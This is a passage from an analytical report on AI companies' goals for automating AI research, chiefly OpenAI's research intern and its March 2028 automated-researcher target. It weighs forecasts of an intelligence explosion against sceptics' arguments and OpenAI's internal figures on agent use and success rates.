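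The Decoder left open whether the reasons for the change were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki gave social ones, writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Pachocki had raised a similar worry in March, saying that data centres might eventually do the work of whole corporations and leave a few people with extremely concentrated power. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about what it promises. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Altman bets on 2028", says that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing on the day it published the plan. There is no direct evidence that the filing affected the plan's wording.

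### OpenAI declares the intern goal met

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern "according to our measurements". Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). The evidence in OpenAI's post concerned the coding agents its researchers were already using every day, and the company did not unveil a new system called the intern.

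Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result, and that nobody outside the company could check it. These points are true, but they don't show that OpenAI invented an easy definition at the last moment. In March, Pachocki had publicly described an intern that could handle tasks of a few days.

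The September definition is looser than Pachocki's, though. He spoke of delegating tasks that would take a person a few days, while the September definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", only some of which have to be that long. "Well-defined" matters a lot because turning a vague idea into a well-defined task is a large part of research, and an intern in this sense can rely on somebody else to have done that part.

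The October goal also said the interns would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers. The September definition doesn't include acceleration, but OpenAI addressed it separately, writing that its figures were consistent with a broader impression among many staff that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of agent use. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Altman had mentioned, which matters less because an intern that needs less hardware is more useful.

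OpenAI did not specify in any version of the goal how often the intern had to succeed or how much help it could receive. A system that can carry out "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days" might complete one three-day task in ten or nine in ten, and the two would be very different to work with. OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, which are shorter than the tasks in the goal.

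OpenAI's agents probably do meet its definition, because the definition requires so little. A human intern also needs clear tasks and regular correction, so "intern" is a fair name. But OpenAI's claim that they do meet it adds little to the measurements themselves, and someone who doubted in August 2026 that AI could do a researcher's job had no strong reason to change their mind in September.

Gear Live suggested watching whether OpenAI's models improve faster than before. Faster improvement would be stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion, but it is too strict a test of whether the intern exists, because an intern can raise labour uplift without speeding up overall progress much.

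### What March 2028 now requires

In September, OpenAI kept the March 2028 date and said it was making strong progress. It described the goal as an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. The intern, by contrast, works under human direction. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but in ordinary English, directing work means specifying what to do, while supervising it means checking what was done. If the company chose the words deliberately, the researcher should decide for itself how to carry out a project.

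It is unclear how much else the 2028 system should decide. OpenAI wrote that people currently set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, but it did not say which of these decisions it expects to hand over by 2028. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, gave his own, reasonable interpretation of an automated researcher, describing the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

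This is the most important gap in the definition. People remain the bottleneck if they have to choose every question, but they might not if the system chooses its own questions well while people watch and can stop it. OpenAI could truthfully describe both arrangements as human supervision.

The September definition makes the subject of the research clearer by mentioning only deep learning and alignment. An "automated AI researcher" could be an AI that does research of any kind or a system that does research on AI, and OpenAI's early statements suggested both. On the livestream, Altman thought it plausible that models would make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. After the March interview, The Decoder described a system for problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. The narrower September goal is easier to reach, but it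 is also the one that matters for the forecasts.

OpenAI has not set a limit on the cost of running its automated researcher. Pachocki said on the October livestream that it would be worth using entire data centres on problems that matter, such as scientific breakthroughs. A system that used a whole data centre to complete one project would meet his description of the goal, but it would do little to bring about the explosion in Aschenbrenner's essay, which depends on running huge numbers of researchers at once. Costs would probably fall after the first success, however. Altman said on the same livestream that the price of a given level of AI ability had dropped about 40-fold a year, and Pachocki expected the cost of automated research to keep falling. At that rate, work that fills a data centre one year would need about a fortieth of one a year later.

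OpenAI could remove most of these doubts by publishing a test before the deadline. The test would need to describe a set of research projects, say who chooses them and who judges the results, and set a success rate and a limit on human help. Without such a test, OpenAI will again be free to decide in March 2028 what counts as success. It could arguably claim success already under the June wording. By mid-August its agents were doing about three workdays for every workday of its human researchers, which could count as a significant fraction of the work.

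Pachocki's personal expectations go further than the company's target. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the same day as the intern announcement, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three years if development stayed on its present path, with AI increasingly driving its own development. Aschenbrenner had also expected another jump as big as the last one, but Pachocki gave no date.

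The essay is also strong evidence that OpenAI was still interested in automating research. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thought OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but it had given priority to RSI and to automating alignment research. He also stressed that greatly accelerating AI research might be the wrong choice for the field as a whole, and he wanted people to remain part of the process. OpenAI's target is an intermediate step towards the outcome Pachocki expected from the current path.

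Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November and still described humans as central to AI development. That description is compatible with every version of the 2028 goal, which was then sixteen months away.

### What other companies have said

Pachocki called it somewhat unusual for OpenAI to publish its internal goals and dates. Other companies' leaders have talked about similar systems, mostly in forecasts, warnings and remarks.

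Anthropic's best-known statement is a forecast by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. A company could run millions of copies, which he compared to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

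Amodei describes a much more capable system than OpenAI does. Millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields could presumably do AI research as well, so his forecast is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to any company target. But Amodei wrote mostly about what such systems could do for medicine, the economy and politics, and he did not promise that Anthropic would build one by a particular date. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, has forecast AI research without people, which is also a prediction about the technology and not a commitment by the company.

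By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was warning that self-improving AI systems did not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (quoted in Der Spiegel, 2026). The warning gave no date. Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but crossing it would call for precautions, and the company does not present it as a goal.

In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now. That remark gives no date for AI doing a researcher's job. Five months later, two researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, argued for a different aim. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) wrote that self-improving AI is dangerous and may take time to achieve fully. They preferred to build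 AI that works well with human researchers at every stage, from the first idea to the experiment, and expected this to be both safer and easier.

Their proposal is a position paper, not Meta's policy, but it bears on the argument over OpenAI's June plan. Altman and Pachocki also wrote of AI and researchers working in tandem, but for a different purpose. Weston and Foerster want to improve the collaboration itself, and they would not necessarily consider a system better because it needed people less. OpenAI wants AI to automate more and more of the research while people keep control of it. If both succeeded, the two approaches might look alike for several years and would differ only when human researchers began to slow the work down.

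Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have no well-known target date for building an automated AI researcher. The lack of a date is weak evidence about how fast they expect to progress, since a company can automate its research without announcing a schedule.

### How OpenAI's goals compare with the forecasts

Aschenbrenner's main forecast is that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, so OpenAI's target is three to fifteen months later, depending on when in 2027 he meant. OpenAI's target is probably also less demanding. His automated researchers take over the whole job, while OpenAI's will have human supervisors, and OpenAI hasn't committed to a number of copies. The superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* is further still from OpenAI's target, because it has to be better than the best human researchers and Altman promised only a "legitimate" researcher on the livestream.

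The slower path in Aschenbrenner's essay is much closer to OpenAI's goal. March 2028 falls in 2027/28, when he expected AI to do more than 90% of AI research and people to remain a bottleneck in the rest. An AI that completes large projects under supervision would fit that description well. OpenAI will be roughly on this path if it meets its goal as Pachocki first stated it, but it could be well behind if it meets only the June version, because a significant fraction may be far less than 90%.

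OpenAI's intern matches Aschenbrenner's forecast less closely. He expected AI in 2026/27 to do roughly an engineer's job, with blind spots elsewhere. An engineer has to notice problems that nobody has written down as tasks, and OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't require that. But the intern arrived early in a period that runs to the end of 2027, so OpenAI had more than a year left to reach the level he forecast.

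OpenAI and the essay differ most about what will follow automated AI researchers. Aschenbrenner's main forecast puts superintelligence in 2028. In October 2025 Pachocki said only that it might be less than a decade away, which allows for any date up to 2035. OpenAI has set no target for how much an automated researcher should speed up progress, while even the essay's slower path has progress at least three times as fast by 2027/28. OpenAI could therefore meet its March 2028 goal even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about the explosion.

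| Source | Kind of statement | What the system must do | Human direction left | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, main forecast | Forecast | An AI researcher's whole job | None needed | 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner, slower path | Forecast | Over 90% of AI research, then all of it | Some human bottlenecks, then none | 2027/28, then 2028/29 |
| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | Scenario | Any coding task the best engineer does, faster and more cheaply | People direct the research | March 2027 |
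| *AI 2027*, superhuman AI researcher | Scenario | All of a company's AI research, including deciding what to try | Little or none | Second half of 2027 |
| OpenAI, research intern | Target, which OpenAI says it has met | Well-defined research tasks, some of them a few days long | People direct it | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, AI researcher | Target | Larger projects autonomously (October 2025 wording); a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research (June 2026 wording) | People supervise; how much they decide is unclear | March 2028 |
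| Amodei, Anthropic | Forecast | Outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, in millions of copies | People set tasks and answer questions | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| Anthropic, quoted in Der Spiegel | Warning | Improve itself | Not specified | No date |
| Weston and Foerster, Meta | Proposal by two researchers | Work with people on AI research, from idea to experiment | People take part at every stage | No date |

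## The view that automated research will come slowly or change less

OpenAI could meet its March 2028 goal without setting off an intelligence explosion, and some researchers expect AI research to go roughly that way. The best known are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, who together wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the two teams wrote together, contrasts the rapid acceleration in *AI 2027* with the gradual, year-on-year improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, like that of earlier technologies.

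They use "normal" to describe a technology that can still have major effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, but he expects its effects to take decades. Factory owners gained little when they only swapped their steam engines for electric ones. It took 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

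That delay would slow AI's effects on the economy, but it wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI. They also doubt that automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, and their reasons bear more directly on Aschenbrenner's forecast.

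### Another generation of tools

Programmers once wrote machine code by hand. According to Narayanan, several waves of tools have since each made them nearly ten times as productive, while the number of software engineering jobs grew about 10,000-fold because there was much more software to write. For years, AI researchers have also had programs that search for better model designs.

Narayanan therefore thinks a company could announce that its AI had built its own successor when not much had changed. The AI might have suggested a long list of small adjustments, which the company tested automatically, keeping those that worked. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a search for the best settings. People use "recursive self-improvement" both for this and, at the other extreme, for AI replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas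 go into AI.

The history of programming is good evidence that large productivity gains need not put people out of work, but weaker evidence about the speed of research. A tenfold gain in AI research would roughly match Aschenbrenner's forecast even if every researcher kept their job. Earlier programming tools also could not design better tools themselves, as automated researchers might.

### The work left over

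*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can test, maintain and take responsibility for. AI mostly speeds up the building. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

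Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Narayanan estimates that building was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. Making that third instantaneous would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. If AI did half the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job would be just under twice as fast, and if AI did 90% of the work at that speed, the job would be about nine times as fast. So the argument that human work limits the speed-up is strong while people do a large share of the work, but much weaker once they do only a tenth of it.

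Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a large share of the work because, as AI takes over simpler decisions, people will move on to harder ones. In a September note, Narayanan predicted that AI could do any task people understand well enough to specify, but that people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. On this view, even automating every task in most office jobs would bring no sudden change.

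Part of their reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI research. They argue that once any company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a company an advantage, so the valuable human decisions move elsewhere. That explains why companies would keep paying people to make decisions, but not why research would stay slow. If every AI company had equally good automated researchers, none would gain a lead, but all their models could improve faster.

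### Learning what to try

People would still make many of the judgements about which ideas to pursue. Sceptics have reason to think AI will be slow to learn this skill, because research choices provide much less feedback than programming problems do. Developers can train a model on programming problems by generating many attempts, checking them automatically and rewarding the ones that work. A research idea may take months to show results, and if it fails, the cause may be a bug or a test that was too small. A company can't repeat its largest training run hundreds of times to learn which of its decisions were good.

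Whole fields can misjudge ideas for much longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a passage of their original essay that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes at length. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

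Aschenbrenner's hundred million automated researchers might achieve less than he expects because they could duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Narayanan adds that people who use similar AI models tend to have similar ideas. A company that ran millions of copies of one model would have to work hard to get different ideas from them.

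But the essay measures progress by how often a field replaces its central ideas, which is a poor guide to how fast AI improves. The essay complains that one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade. In that time AI went from GPT-2 to systems that do much of a programmer's work, so modest improvements to one design can evidently add up to a large advance.

Sceptics also doubt that success on well-specified tasks will carry over to open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes a small test in which expert judges rejected both papers that agents produced. A month later, Narayanan wrote that agents might overcome such weaknesses in the near future, and he made an argument that doesn't rely on them.

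Narayanan and Kapoor's position on efficiency is harder to defend. They accept that AI can quickly make AI systems faster and cheaper, because those gains are easy to check, but they don't expect this to produce explosive progress. Yet algorithmic progress, meaning greater efficiency, accounts for about half of the growth in Aschenbrenner's trend lines. They would have to show that AI can mostly find efficiency gains such as running an existing model more cheaply, which do little to help a company train a more capable one.

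Some people doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion but still expect fast progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicted in March that superhuman coding assistants would help bring at least a year of rapid progress at the leading companies. He thinks self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, both took part in the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*. Toner and colleagues found there that the same data can fit both views. If AI automates more tasks and meets no obstacle, the obstacle may not exist, or research may not have reached it yet.

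The *AI 2027* forecasters extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks, and got a date in late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Responding to a chart of such figures in September, Narayanan saw no sign that an explosion was close. He argued that people can delegate tasks without fully automating them, automate the tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress, in turn, need not mean recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not mean an explosion. Anthropic's trend is evidence about the early steps in that chain, but the forecasters' date depends on the later ones.

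Toner and colleagues list indicators that could help more. The table shows what each view would lead one to expect from four of them.

| Indicator | If people remain a bottleneck | If an explosion is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own work | They keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do | They run out of such work |
| Compute for experiments | Most goes to experiments that people designed | More and more goes to experiments that AI designed |
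| Credit for improvements | People would deserve to be first author of most | AI would deserve to be first author of most |
| Compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard | Falls somewhat faster for a while, then settles into a steady rate | Falls faster and faster |

The last row comes closest to a direct test because it measures progress itself rather than who does the work. But extra compute for experiments could produce the same speed-up, and Tadepalli suspected that this was partly the case at Anthropic.

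Tests of the models could give earlier warning. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research skills on a ladder with four rungs, which are engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas and setting a research strategy. At the time of writing they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warned that AI might show little progress on them until shortly before it could do everything. They suggested measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. A sceptic could fairly object that this assumes the rungs are evenly spaced.

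The companies hold most of the best evidence. Toner and colleagues note that the companies may publish selectively, for instance to attract investors, and that the laws then in force did little to make them disclose how far they had automated their research.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

A broader group of experts also gives much later dates than *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The participants included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

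The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

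The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. People often quote such dates without mentioning the assumption. Combining the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so their median date without the assumption would be later, perhaps in the late 2050s.

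These dates don't contradict a forecast of automated AI research in 2027, because the question covers nearly all non-physical work, and AI could outdo AI researchers long before it outdid the best lawyers, teachers and managers. The dates do conflict with the idea that superintelligence would follow within a year or so, unless the panel also expects AI research to be automated late. The median can't show whether the experts doubt that AI research will be automated early or that superintelligence would follow so quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers the panel's earlier forecasts, also found wide disagreement between experts, though the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

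The survey also predates the strongest evidence for acceleration. It closed about four months before OpenAI announced its intern and six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looked slow when the survey closed. The median expert forecast was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median among superforecasters was 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, three days before it closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

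### The forecasters' reply

The strongest part of the AI Futures Project's response to *AI as Normal Technology* is about the AI companies themselves. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI, but AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there will be no single moment when self-improvement begins, but it forecasts smooth growth that becomes very steep.

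The group responds to the objection about slow feedback by arguing that people also learn from limited experience. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. If AI learned as much from each example as a person does, scarce feedback would hold it back much less, and the group sees no reason why AI should stop at the human level.

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that it caps the speed-up only while people's share of the work stays fixed. If faster coding soon leads to models with better judgement, those models will take over part of the remaining work and the cap will rise. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects AI to end up doing the research from end to end, though he calls this a reluctant view. Nobody has shown that models' judgement will improve this quickly, and the sceptics haven't shown that new human work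 will always appear in time to replace the old.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "dramatic returns" to AI progress should follow if the bottlenecks prove easy to remove. They could accept a single speed-up without concluding that this had happened. The *AI 2027* forecasters estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Amdahl's law would give if AI had made about 40% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged. Sceptics also have reasons to be wary of the measurement behind that estimate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the measurement and that it was published shortly before the company's planned stock market listing.

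Narayanan and Kapoor would find it much harder to explain a speed-up that kept growing. If AI made research two, then four, then eight times as fast, people's share of the original work could be no more than an eighth, and any new work they had taken on could not be slowing research much. Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to give up the claim that human work remains the bottleneck in AI research.

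The sceptics could still hold that the effects outside AI research would be slow. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the drug's designer is. Some workshop participants shared Tadepalli's doubt about other fields, where data are slow to collect. Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether models learn new tasks from fewer examples as AI research becomes more automated. If they did, this part of the sceptics' case would weaken too.

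## How much AI research is done by AI inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's researchers now run AI agents for many more hours than they work themselves, but the agents finish fewer than half of their longer tasks without help, according to reports OpenAI published in September and November 2026. The reports contain some of the first numbers from inside a leading company on how much work people still have to do, which the sceptics' case depends on.

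### Agent hours and what they are worth

OpenAI's staff switched to agents in about a year. Until August 2025, Codex, the company's coding agent, accounted for less than a tenth of the average employee's tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the median user in research was generating 56 times as many tokens as in November 2025. Use also rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department, so part of the increase in research reflects a company-wide change of habits.

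The two later reports cover the research staff in more detail.

| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time per researcher's workday | 3.1 agent-workdays (mid-August) | 5.7 agent-workdays |
| Median researcher's daily use | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Success without help, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
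| Success without help, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday, spread over several agents at once. The total includes time spent on dead ends as well as time spent solving the problem, so it isn't equivalent to three extra days of research. OpenAI also uses "researcher" loosely, for everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

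The dollar figures use API prices, which outside customers pay for the same models. At those prices, $2,400 a day is about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Median use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, while running time less than doubled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI said more expensive models and changes in how the agents work may have contributed to the latest increase. The dollar figures therefore probably overstate how much the agents' work has grown.

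In a survey in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). As a rough estimate, if 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the labour uplift is 100/60, or about 1.7. Each researcher then gains two thirds of a workday from 5.7 agent-workdays, so eight hours of an agent's time is equivalent to a little under one hour of a researcher's.

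The median respondent would have given up only 30% of the team's compute, which suggests that researchers find compute harder to spare than colleagues. Economists often assume that output depends on two inputs like this:

output = staff^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*).

If losing 40% of the staff slows research as much as losing 30% of the compute, *a* is about 0.41. Agents that make up for either loss would then make the team's research about 1.2 times as fast, much less than the labour uplift of 1.7. This calculation is rough and relies on answers to a hypothetical question, but it shows how people can feel that agents have transformed their work when research is only slightly faster.

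### What the agents do

In its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and it kept growing. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

The figure for planning is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning takes few tokens. A researcher could ask an agent which of ten experiments to run, follow its advice, and use fewer tokens than fixing one bug would. OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities is better evidence that researchers haven't handed over such decisions.

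Changes in how researchers get help are another sign of how much they use AI, and one that doesn't depend on counting tokens. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main internal technical support channel, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take their questions to another channel run by people. They are probably getting good enough answers elsewhere.

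How well the agents do depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, so the gap doesn't show that agents are three times better at monitoring. But an average success rate is a poor guide to how fast research can go, because an idea that needs both kinds of work will be delayed by the kind that agents do badly.

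OpenAI also interviewed researchers, who criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality output. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

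The comment about pretraining may be the most important finding in either report, since the sceptics expect people to remain better at coming up with ideas, but it is also one of the vaguest. Codex could have proposed a new idea, or run an analysis that gave a researcher the idea. Toner and colleagues suggested asking whether AI would deserve to be first author of most improvements, and OpenAI's researchers seem to describe something more like a useful co-author on some of them.

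### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI calculated the success rates in its September report by using an AI agent to classify the tasks researchers had given Codex as successes or failures. It grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. For the November report, it updated the method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

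An AI judge can check that a program runs and passes a test, but it may miss a flaw that makes the result useless. METR (2025) studied this problem by giving agents 18 real issues from two open-source software projects and judging the solutions by automated tests and by hand. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average to resolve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed the tests for 38% of the issues, but none was good enough to add to the project without more work. Agents have improved a lot since then, and OpenAI's classifier may be stricter than a set of tests. Still, a result that looks finished can fail later. In October, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by one of its internal models the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument.

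Counting only tasks with a known outcome probably also raises the measured success rate. The outcome of a bug fix is easier to find out than that of an open-ended investigation, and agents tend to be better at work that is easy to check. Abandoned tasks may also leave less of a record than successful ones, whose code ends up in the company's software. The bias could go the other way if researchers complain about failures but don't mention successes.

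Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably choose ones they expect an agent to manage, which makes the success rate higher than it would be for research work in general. The 46% success rate covers only delegated tasks, so it doesn't measure how much of the research AI does. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks without help.

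The effect of these choices on the trend is harder to predict. Success rates rise if researchers get better at picking suitable tasks, even if the agents don't improve. The Rundown AI offers this as a partial explanation. But people also tend to give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The staff's work also changed during the year. OpenAI's tally of safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area.

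The way the November report counts success makes the agents look less useful than they are. An agent that works for hours but needs a single sentence of guidance doesn't count as succeeding without help, even though it may have saved the researcher most of a day.

The rates are probably higher than agents would achieve across a researcher's whole workload. The improvement is more believable. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months, and a change in what people delegated seems unlikely to explain all of that, given how much the models improved over the same period.

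### Does the evidence support the intern claim?

OpenAI's automated intern is supposed to manage some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates the company has highlighted only cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they support that claim indirectly at best.

The midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges of task length are three and six hours, and the October success rate falls by about a quarter between them, from 46% to 35%. As a rough extrapolation, if the rate falls by another quarter each time task length doubles, agents would complete about 20% of three-day tasks without help. The same calculation with the March figures gives about 4%. But a three-day task contains four six-hour stretches, and if agents are as likely to fail in each stretch as in a six-hour task, the October rate for three-day tasks would be below 2%.

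The first estimate fits the gap between the two ranges better, but two data points are very few, and researchers may be especially selective about the long tasks they delegate. The task lengths are also uncertain. In its June study of Codex use, OpenAI had an AI model estimate how long requests would take a person, and called the resulting thresholds "directional rather than exact".

An intern that completed 20% of three-day tasks could still be useful. Delegating would avoid an average of 4.8 hours of work per task (20% of 24 hours), so it would save time overall if writing the instructions and checking the result took less than that. Human direction, which OpenAI's definition allows, would raise the success rate. In the September figures, people had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI didn't say for how long. The duration matters because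 answering one question is a normal part of supervising an intern, but if the researcher has to find the mistake and work out how to fix it, the intern hasn't done much of the difficult work.

The most useful missing figure is agents' success rate on multi-day tasks with a fixed amount of human help. Skilled researchers' success rate on the same tasks would also help, because research often fails for reasons unrelated to the person doing it. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its researchers can rely on agents for tasks that take a few days.

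### More code, but few more experiments

In September, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and reached a record in August. One might expect many more experiments if agents were doing most of the research. But the company pointed out that its compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

The November charts suggest that the rise has slowed. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) noted that token use had grown about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had followed a similar trend, and Grendel1209 estimated that a naive reading would imply researchers were eight times as productive. But experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found a similar gap between code and releases in ordinary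 software work.

The simplest explanation is a shortage of compute. Agents can write the code for a hundred experiments in a day, but they don't add chips to run them on. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks become less important. The security restrictions it placed on training over the summer may also have temporarily limited the number of experiments.

Human attention could be the limit instead. Researchers have to decide which experiments deserve compute and what the results mean, and if they can think properly about only a few results a week, there is little point in running dozens of experiments. OpenAI could tell whether compute or attention is scarce by checking whether experiments are waiting for chips or finished experiments are waiting for someone to read them.

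Research may also have sped up in a way that the number of experiments doesn't reflect. Researchers might be running larger experiments, or agents might be catching bugs beforehand, so that a team needs one run where it used to need three. Progress could then be much faster even if the number of experiments stayed flat.

If a shortage of compute explains the plateau, that would support James Bradbury's objection to Aschenbrenner that researchers without enough compute contribute little. A shortage of human attention would be a more temporary obstacle, because it would disappear if AI learned to judge results as well as people do. If each experiment has instead become more useful, the plateau is not evidence against an intelligence explosion.

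Much of the extra code may not be very valuable. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for things they would never have spent a day on before.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps

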